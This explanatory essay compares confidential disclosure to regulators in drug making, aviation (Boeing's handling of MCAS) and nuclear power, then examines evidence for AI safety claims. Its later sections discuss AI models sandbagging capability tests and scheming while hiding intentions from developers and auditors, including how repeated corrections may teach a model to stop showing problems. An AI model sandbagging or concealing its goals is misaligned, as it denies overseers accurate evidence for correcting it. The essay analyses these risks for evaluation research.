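A company that sells tablets often buys the active ingredient from another firm, which may not want to reveal how it makes the ingredient. The FDA needs to know this before it approves the tablets, so the ingredient maker can send the information directly to the FDA in a *drug master file*, a confidential submission about a factory, a process or a material. According to the FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, other companies can refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents.

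The ingredient maker writes a letter of authorisation for each customer. Johnson (2026) tells companies in *Letters of Authorization* that the FDA cannot open the maker's drug master file without one. The FDA neither approves nor rejects the file, and its reviewers assess the contents only when an application refers to them. So a supplier that advertises a drug master file has shown that it sent the FDA some documents, not that anyone found them satisfactory.

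Packaging makers can do the same. A rubber stopper maker that won't give a drug company its recipe can file it with the FDA instead, according to the FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)*. The reference article *Drug Master File* describes a European version of the file with two parts. The drug company gets the part it needs to judge the ingredient's quality, and only the authorities see the confidential manufacturing details.

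The buyer can still test each delivery, but a buyer that doesn't know the method may not know which impurities to look for. In 2018, companies in many countries recalled valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, because some of it contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. A Chinese ingredient maker had changed its process several years earlier, and the new reaction produced NDMA as a by-product. Routine purity tests did not cover NDMA. Regulators had access to the new method, but they did not foresee the problem either.

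### Certificates for materials that might carry BSE

Some medicines contain materials from cattle, such as the gelatin in capsules. Cattle can carry bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), which can cause a fatal brain disease in people. It is one of a group called transmissible spongiform encephalopathies (TSEs). No practical test can show that a batch is free of TSEs, because the standard way to measure infectivity is to inject samples into animals and wait months or years to see whether they fall ill.

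The evidence is therefore about the process: which country the animals came from, which tissue the supplier used and how the supplier treated it. Suppose one animal in 10,000 is infected, the tissue carries a thousandth as much infectivity as brain, and the treatment destroys 99.9% of it. On average, the finished material would carry one ten-billionth of the infectivity of the same weight of infected brain. If the supplier had lied about the country and one animal in 100 was infected, the average would be a hundred times higher, but the choice of tissue and the treatment would still give a good deal of protection.

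European regulators apply the criteria in the European Commission's *Note for guidance on minimising the risk of transmitting animal spongiform encephalopathy* (2011). A supplier can submit a file of evidence to the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM), which requires a risk assessment for every material from a susceptible animal. The EDQM's *Content of the Dossier for a Substance for TSE Risk Assessment* (2018) sets out what the file should contain. If the assessors are satisfied, they issue a *certificate of suitability*, and a drug company that buys the material can put the certificate in its application without seeing the file. The Dutch medicines regulator, MEB, prefers a certificate but also accepts scientific data that show compliance.

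British nuclear inspectors would probably object that a certificate is nearly useless without the supporting detail. But EDQM is a public body that does this work for medicines regulators, whereas a private firm usually certifies an industrial sensor. The drug company still has to trust the supplier's account of where the animals came from and the assessors' judgement of that account.

### Arguments for and against confidentiality

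The usual argument for confidentiality is that a competitor could copy a published method. A supplier might also refuse to sell to a small customer that asked for too much information, as makers of sensors with proprietary firmware sometimes do in the nuclear industry. Drug master files avoid this problem, and one file can support applications from several companies, according to FDA training slides. Security is another reason, since a detailed description of a reactor's protection system could help someone attack it.

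People may also report mistakes more frankly in private. American pilots can report their own errors to a confidential scheme. The FAA funds it but NASA runs it, because pilots are less likely to confide in the agency that can take away their licences.

The main argument against confidentiality is that it leaves fewer people able to find an error. Suppose the regulator's reviewers had an 80% chance of noticing a flaw in a manufacturing method. If ten drug companies could also read the file, and each had an independent one in five chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that everyone missed it would fall from 20% to about 2%. In practice, many companies would assume that somebody else had checked, so the benefit would be smaller.

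Confidentiality can also make regulators dependent on the firms they oversee. If only the company's engineers understand a system, the regulator has to ask them what matters, and no outsider knows enough to notice if the answer is incomplete.

These arguments do not apply equally to every reader. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep a recipe from a customer who might copy it, but a weak reason to keep it from a regulator legally required to keep it confidential. Of these reasons, only the need for frankness could justify withholding anything from the regulator, and it is a much better reason to withhold an employee's admission of a mistake than a fact about the product.

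### How Boeing changed the 737 MAX's software

Some of the regulator's staff lacked information they needed about the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing began the programme in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to the existing 737, which sits so low that the engines had to go further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, the pilot's control column responded less smoothly than the rules allow. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

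MCAS was originally designed to act only between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound, and to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing lowered the minimum speed to about 0.2 times the speed of sound and raised the limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then act at nearly any speed the aircraft flew, including soon after take-off.

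MCAS also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged such sensors on American aircraft. An earlier version of MCAS, on a Boeing military tanker, used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls. On both flights that crashed, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

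### What the FAA's reviewers knew

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, and no rule required the company to do so.

In 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, stressing that it was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA accepted the plan.

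Two groups at the FAA needed to know about MCAS. One decided whether the aircraft met the airworthiness rules, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* it signed with the Department of Justice in January 2021, Boeing admitted that it told the training group in June 2015 that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns. It later told the airworthiness group, but not the training group, about the wider speed range.

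On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the training group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it at the time. That August, the group provisionally decided that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could learn the differences on a computer, without time in a full flight simulator.

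In November 2016, the chief technical pilot found MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing later admitted that the two men had then deceived the training group by not correcting its mistaken belief. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

Boeing replied to the committee that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes calling it new, and that FAA personnel had observed the expanded version during test flights. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS. But it criticized Boeing for playing the system down and giving different groups different pieces of information, so that nobody at the FAA had all of it.

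### What delegation contributed

Boeing's own employees made many of the certification findings on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first retained approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the latest version of the other because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the final version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

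Some of Boeing's authorised employees had raised concerns about MCAS. In December 2015, one of them asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger it. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against him, the same engineer raised the problem of it activating repeatedly. Colleagues decided that neither problem required a redesign, partly because they expected pilots to cope. The committee found that the concerns never reached the FAA. Delegation gave the FAA no reliable way to hear from an expert who had seen the danger.

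The FAA also commissioned an international technical review, whose members came from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and was not involved enough to assess independently the work Boeing proposed. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical matters. The reviewers also heard of signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA. Most aviation authorities delegate some work, and the reviewers thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator was sufficiently involved.

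It is hard to say whether better information would have prevented the crashes. The reviewers, quoted by the House committee, said that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a formal *issue paper* on MCAS if they had fully understood it. They thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers for the 737 MAX was specifically about MCAS. But the airworthiness group knew about the wider speed range and did not stop the design, so sending the FAA more documents might not have been enough.

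### What the investigators concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS changed, and that nobody had assessed the system as a whole. Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modifying an older aircraft, but the rules did not require enough analysis of how the changes would interact. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA had found gaps in what Boeing told it, but no "noncompliances".

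The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. It blamed commercial pressure, faulty assumptions about pilots and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, and accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning it served the company it was supposed to regulate. In an internal FAA survey that the staff obtained, 43% of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not believe it would address safety concerns.

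The Department of Justice took a narrower view in 2021. It charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA's training group, but said the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Prosecutors were asking whether a specific crime had occurred, while the committee was judging the whole programme, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. This included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, equal to what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, but compensation for airlines and bereaved families brought the total to about ten times the expected saving.

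In May 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty (Department of Justice, 2024), but a judge rejected the deal. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million in fines and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. In return, prosecutors asked the court to drop the charge, and the judge did so in November 2025.

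### The 2020 law and the return of authority to Boeing

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. They must also disclose any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. These duties would almost certainly have covered both MCAS and the ten-second simulator result.

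The law also stops the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and can fine managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

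The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. The certificate is the final approval each aircraft needs before delivery. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue them for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Associated Press). Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, called this a significant milestone for Boeing as it increased production.

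The FAA said its inspectors and Boeing's had been making similar findings. That is reasonable evidence that Boeing's inspectors were not generally more lenient, at least while they knew the FAA was comparing results. But the two groups were inspecting different aircraft, so the comparison could not show whether Boeing's staff would miss a rare defect that the FAA would catch. It also reveals little about the problem with MCAS, which was a fault in the approved design.

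### What regulators can demand

American regulators have broadly similar powers in the three industries, but the nuclear regulator has the closest view of daily work.

| Power | Medicines (FDA) | Aviation (FAA) | Nuclear power (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on demand | Yes, at reasonable times | Yes, at approved manufacturers | Yes, at any time |
| Resident inspectors | No | No general requirement, but the FAA increased its presence at Boeing's factories in 2024 | Yes, at every operating plant |
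| Raw data | Production and laboratory records for prescription drugs | Design, production and test data | Any record relevant to the licence |
| Duty to report | Within three working days for contamination and some other defects in drugs already on sale | Usually within 24 hours of confirming a listed type of failure | Within an hour for an emergency, and two working days for other significant safety information |
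| Withdrawal of approval | Usually after the chance of a hearing, or at once for an imminent hazard | At once in an emergency | At once if safety requires it |

The FDA's powers are weakest abroad, where it cannot force a factory to admit its inspectors. If a company refuses an inspection, as a Chinese heparin consolidator partly did, the FDA can block its products at the border. But blocking a drug is difficult when patients depend on it. A sudden ban on Baxter's heparin, for example, could have caused a dangerous shortage.

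Resident inspectors can walk around a plant, attend meetings and compare what they see with the paperwork. The NRC moves them to another plant after a few years to keep them from becoming too close to the staff. But Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid. They had the right to look at the metal but little reason to insist, because they trusted the plant's own inspections.

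The right to see raw data has a similar limit. The FAA could have demanded the result of Boeing's 2012 simulator test, but its staff did not know there was anything to ask for. A duty to volunteer information helps only if it does not depend too much on the company's judgement of what is important. The NRC's two-day rule covers information that the licensee has identified as significant for safety. Boeing's engineers had discussed repeated MCAS activation in 2016 and concluded that it was not a safety problem, so a similar rule might not have made them report it. The 2020 law is stricter because it names the kinds of system that a manufacturer must disclose, whether or not its engineers are worried about them.

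## Whether training records can show that an AI model lacks a capability

A regulator with access to all of an AI company's files would still not find a specification of everything the company's model can do. Engineers decide what flight software should do before they write it, whereas developers train a language model on a large amount of text, at first to predict the next word, and then test it to find out what it has learned. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of such systems as "discovered after training rather than defined before it". Aviation's records mostly show that each step of the work matched the one before it, starting from a written requirement, so records of that kind reveal little about an ability that nobody asked for.

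### When there is no requirement to trace

Aviation regulators already face a smaller version of this problem, because manufacturers want to put machine learning into aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to recognise a runway in a camera image. Its engineers can still write the requirement that the network recognise runways, but they cannot break it down into rules for the network's thousands of weights, the way engineers could break down the requirements for the spoiler software. They can trace the code that runs the network back to the network's definition, but no further. A complete record would therefore show that the computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network recognises runways.

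Engineers also normally list the ways each part could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft. But the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour at all.

The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which stays the same after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA still treats learning AI as a research topic. A language model whose weights stay fixed between releases counts as learned AI, although each update would need a new assessment.

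The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems because they require manufacturers to show that equipment does its job and that its failures are tolerable. It suggests extensive stress testing and wants companies to start with low-risk uses. But a network in an aircraft has one job and a known range of conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of jobs, so testers have to think of the dangerous ones themselves.

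In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on tests after development. They write that an aerospace system is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash. They want AI developers to justify their own decisions in the same way, including changes to training that limit what a model learns about weapons. This assumes that developers know how such decisions affect the finished model. Aircraft engineers can rely on decades of measurements, but AI developers have only begun to measure the effects of leaving something out of the training data.

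### Inability arguments and low test scores

An *inability argument* is a claim that an AI system is safe with respect to a particular harm because it lacks the capability to cause it. If a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer does not have to show that the model would refuse to help or that its safeguards would withstand an attack.

The usual evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability is a low score on tests of that capability. How much the score means depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a test result without details of the elicitation describes only the set-up the testers used. In their illustration, if nine features of a test, such as the prompts, the tools and the time allowed for reasoning, each preserve 95% of a model's performance,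 only 63% is left (0.95⁹). If each preserves 90%, 39% is left. They acknowledge that real features interact, so these figures are only a guide.

Readers often cannot tell how well a model's capabilities were elicited. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only about 21% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A company testing its own model has better access and more at stake, but an outsider still needs a record of the set-up to judge the score. Such a record is process evidence, like the version records for the infusion pump.

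A low score can also result from *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance on a capability test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

Weak elicitation and sandbagging both limit what testing can establish. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If the tests would miss it 30% of the time, a low score reduces that chance to about 7%. If much better elicitation cut the miss rate to 5%, a low score would reduce the chance to about 1.2%. But if one capable model in ten would also sandbag without anyone noticing, the tests would miss the capability 14.5% of the time, and the chance after a low score would be about 3.5%. Most of the remaining risk would then come from sandbagging, and more effort on prompts and tools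 would do little to reduce that risk.

Training records might help because they are evidence about how the model came to have or lack the capability. Developers can already offer several kinds of these records.

### Removing dangerous text from the training data

A model may never learn a subject that is missing from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge of biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch with the same design but different data, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). In the strictest version, a program discarded any document that contained at least two from a list of suspect terms. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck suspect documents in the final stage, and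 removed about 5% of that stage's documents.

To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

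The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by giving the models up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps.

This experiment is the closest thing in AI to a drug maker's validation study, because it compares models trained with and without filtering. It also has the same weakness as the kill curve for spores, because someone has to extrapolate from the results. The models were small, and the researchers had not trained them to compete with the best open models of their size. A company with a far larger model would have to show that filtering works as well at that scale, and training a second model without filtering for comparison would be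 extremely expensive.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. The filtering record is accurate about the model's weights, but a regulator can learn little from it about a product that can search the web. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful subjects, stopped the model from using information supplied in the prompt. None of the defences they tested held when the model was both trained further and given the missing information.

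In one experiment, the researchers expected that training on deliberately false biology would suppress the dangerous knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. Even if a developer had recorded this step accurately, a reader would have taken it for an extra precaution.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking probably falls between the two, because it requires some specialised facts but also a lot of ordinary programming and fault-finding, which a developer wants the model to learn. A model with those ordinary skills could work out much of what the filter removed.

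If a developer filters hazardous material out of its training data and can afford to train an unfiltered version as well, comparing the two models' test scores is far more informative than describing the filter. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks. The filtered model scores 80% on a hacking test, an unfiltered version scores 90%, and the company's previous model scored 30%. The filter has removed only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the filtered model still has most of the capability.

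O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data without saying precisely what they removed or how they judged success. Such a statement is about as informative as the validation studies at the Changzhou heparin plant, which never established that the process removed impurities.

### Counting the operations used in training

A simpler training record is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, known as *training compute*. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so legislators have used it to decide which models need attention. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk.

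A threshold like this treats low compute as a reason to expect that a model lacks the most dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt this in December 2026, when he said that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

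*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. It also points out that proposals for international agreements often depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and would miss dangerous models trained on smaller clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, which the word "most" allows.

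A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Lowering the threshold tenfold would then offset about two years of improvement.

Other figures from training also leave out some capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies pace their work with limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same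 loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only decides which models to examine. Compute is useful for this because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts and does not have to agree with anyone about how to test the model. McCandlish also wanted to keep thresholds. He said that 10²⁶ had been a starting point when Anthropic supported SB 53, that the company had proposed 10²⁵ since June, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do. These are good reasons to use compute as a trigger for testing, but not to accept a low figure as evidence that a capability is absent.

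### Keeping a history of the training run

A single total does not show what happened during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training as well as the finished model. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, is concerned with *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or capabilities.

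According to Apollo, a scheming model would escape detection in its final form only if it chose well when to scheme and its developers could not follow its reasoning. Earlier in training, it might not yet be good at hiding its scheming. Assessors could therefore test *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. They could also inspect the training data and training tasks to see whether training had rewarded scheming. Checkpoint tests alone cannot show this, because the model may behave differently on a test than it did in training.

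Apollo also wants developers to record each problem they saw during training and what they did about it. Suppose a model's written reasoning shows it planning to cheat. The developer can repair the task that rewarded cheating, or train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible by itself, but enough of them may teach the model to stop showing the problem.

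If a test misses a problem 10% of the time, and a model is tested independently after each of ten superficial corrections that leave the problem in place, the model has about a 65% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A file that covers only the final version would contain the pass and none of the failures. Officials had similarly incomplete records for Cutter's polio vaccine, because manufacturers submitted protocols only for the lots they wanted to release.

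Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows how best to test for one, and there is no agreed limit on how much correction is too much. Apollo also has an interest in the proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. Its practical case is still fairly strong, since much of the work could run alongside training without delaying a release.

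The proposal concerns a model's goals more than its capabilities, but the same training history could support or undermine an argument that the model lacks a capability. If a checkpoint scored 60% on a test of a dangerous skill and the final model scored 20%, the developer would have to explain the drop. According to earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote, further training often changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves the capability in place, and a little more training can bring it back. Low scores at every checkpoint would be more reassuring, provided that each test used good elicitation methods.

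### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's leading models, was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally.

DeepMind's argument has two parts. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the best humans and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in) to cause severe harm. DeepMind supported this with published research and its own analysis of threats. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two, which DeepMind argued from tests on stand-in tasks. If both parts are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's goals are acceptable.

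The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is stronger if the capability requires two abilities and the evidence about each is independent. Suppose the tests justify 80% confidence that the model lacks the stealth it would need and 80% confidence that it lacks the awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance that it has both is 4%. But if one cause, such as poor elicitation, would make both sets of tests wrong together, the chance could be as high as 20%.

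Confidence in the whole argument also can't exceed confidence in its first part, that severe harm requires both abilities. An assessor who is 90% sure of that part would be about 86% confident in the whole argument in the independent case (0.9 × 0.96), and perfect tests would raise that to only 90%.

### Four months of outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

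The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that they would not all follow the first person to speak. They then checked the logic step by step, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, weighed the test results and wrote counter-arguments. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, which is the attitude Haddon-Cave had found missing from military safety cases. Their method, Assurance 2.0, which reviewer Robin Bloomfield helped to develop, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion.

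The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim, setting out its argument and some of the objections to it, and designing thoughtful tests that it released for others to use. They considered its case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing an advanced model.

The reviewers first struggled to work out what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The safety case also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory or safeguards. It was unclear whether internal use meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make a decision or had written it purely as research.

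The reviewers also found no hazard analyses of the kind that would normally support a safety case in other industries. These identify what could go wrong, estimate the risk and derive safety requirements from it. If DeepMind had such documents, it had not published them. The reviewers' own analysis found routes to harm that the argument did not cover. For instance, staff might rely so heavily on one model that their checks weakened, and a later model might exploit the weaker checks. A model could also cause severe harm through ordinary unreliability, without any scheming.

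The reviewers looked for counter-examples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both accidents, one bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the losses from CrowdStrike's update exceed it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

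The reviewers judged how strongly the tests supported each version of DeepMind's claims:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks such stealth in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness tested | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

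The stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than their number suggested. The situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging. Even if Gemini's scores were accurate, the safety case might not stay valid for long, because developers want models to understand their situation and are working to improve some of the abilities the argument assumes are missing. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what new behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

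### What DeepMind and its reviewers can answer

DeepMind's defenders can fairly object that the reviewers judged published research by the standard for deploying a dangerous system. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. Defenders can also point out that the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to intend harm, find an opportunity and avoid suspicion while it prepared. Poor results on tests of planning and concealment are relevant evidence that a model could not do this.

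On the accidents, the reviewers reply, reasonably, that a model with permission to change important software might do serious damage with a single change that looked like an ordinary mistake. Investigators might identify the cause afterwards, but at Knight Capital the damage took only 45 minutes. This argument depends on what access the model has, so the reviewers wanted a description of where and how DeepMind used it.

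Barrett and colleagues also argue that tests of the finished model cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without evidence about the developer's process and organisation. They cite aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where product tests are never enough alone. The analogy supports their argument for records of versions, test set-ups, access and oversight, which an AI company can keep much as a maker of infusion pumps does. It is weaker for training records, because a steriliser's temperature chart is persuasive only because experiments have linked temperature to the death of spores. Apart from studies such as *Deep Ignorance*, AI developers have few experiments that link a step in training to a missing capability.

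The best argument for training records is that they can make other explanations for a low score less likely, even if they cannot show by themselves that a capability is absent. In the earlier example, a model with a low score still had about a 3.5% chance of having the dangerous capability, because one capable model in ten would sandbag unnoticed. If a clean training history reduced that one in ten to one in 50, the chance would fall to about 1.7%. The one in 50 is an assumption. To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to train models that sandbag, give assessors their full training histories, and count how many the assessors still missed.

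## What outside evaluators with confidential access to AI companies can confirm

Assessors can study a model's training history only if its developer lets them see it. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to show the FDA how the drug is made, even if it keeps that information from everyone else. AI companies have mostly chosen which outsiders see their unpublished records, and on what terms. An outside review of a model therefore means little until we know what the reviewers saw and what they had to take on trust.

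### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company, including those from models it uses only internally.

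At AAL-3 auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet. AAL-4 is so hard because auditors would have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses, and that the company has not left a training run or a bad result out of its files. Accurate files can still be misleading if the failures are missing, as they were for Cutter's polio vaccine.

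Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. A company could show the most sensitive items to only a few auditors, on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise them.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

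### METR's review of a claim about automated research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews based on confidential material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines an inability argument. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It argued that the model could not easily do the job of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and that automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

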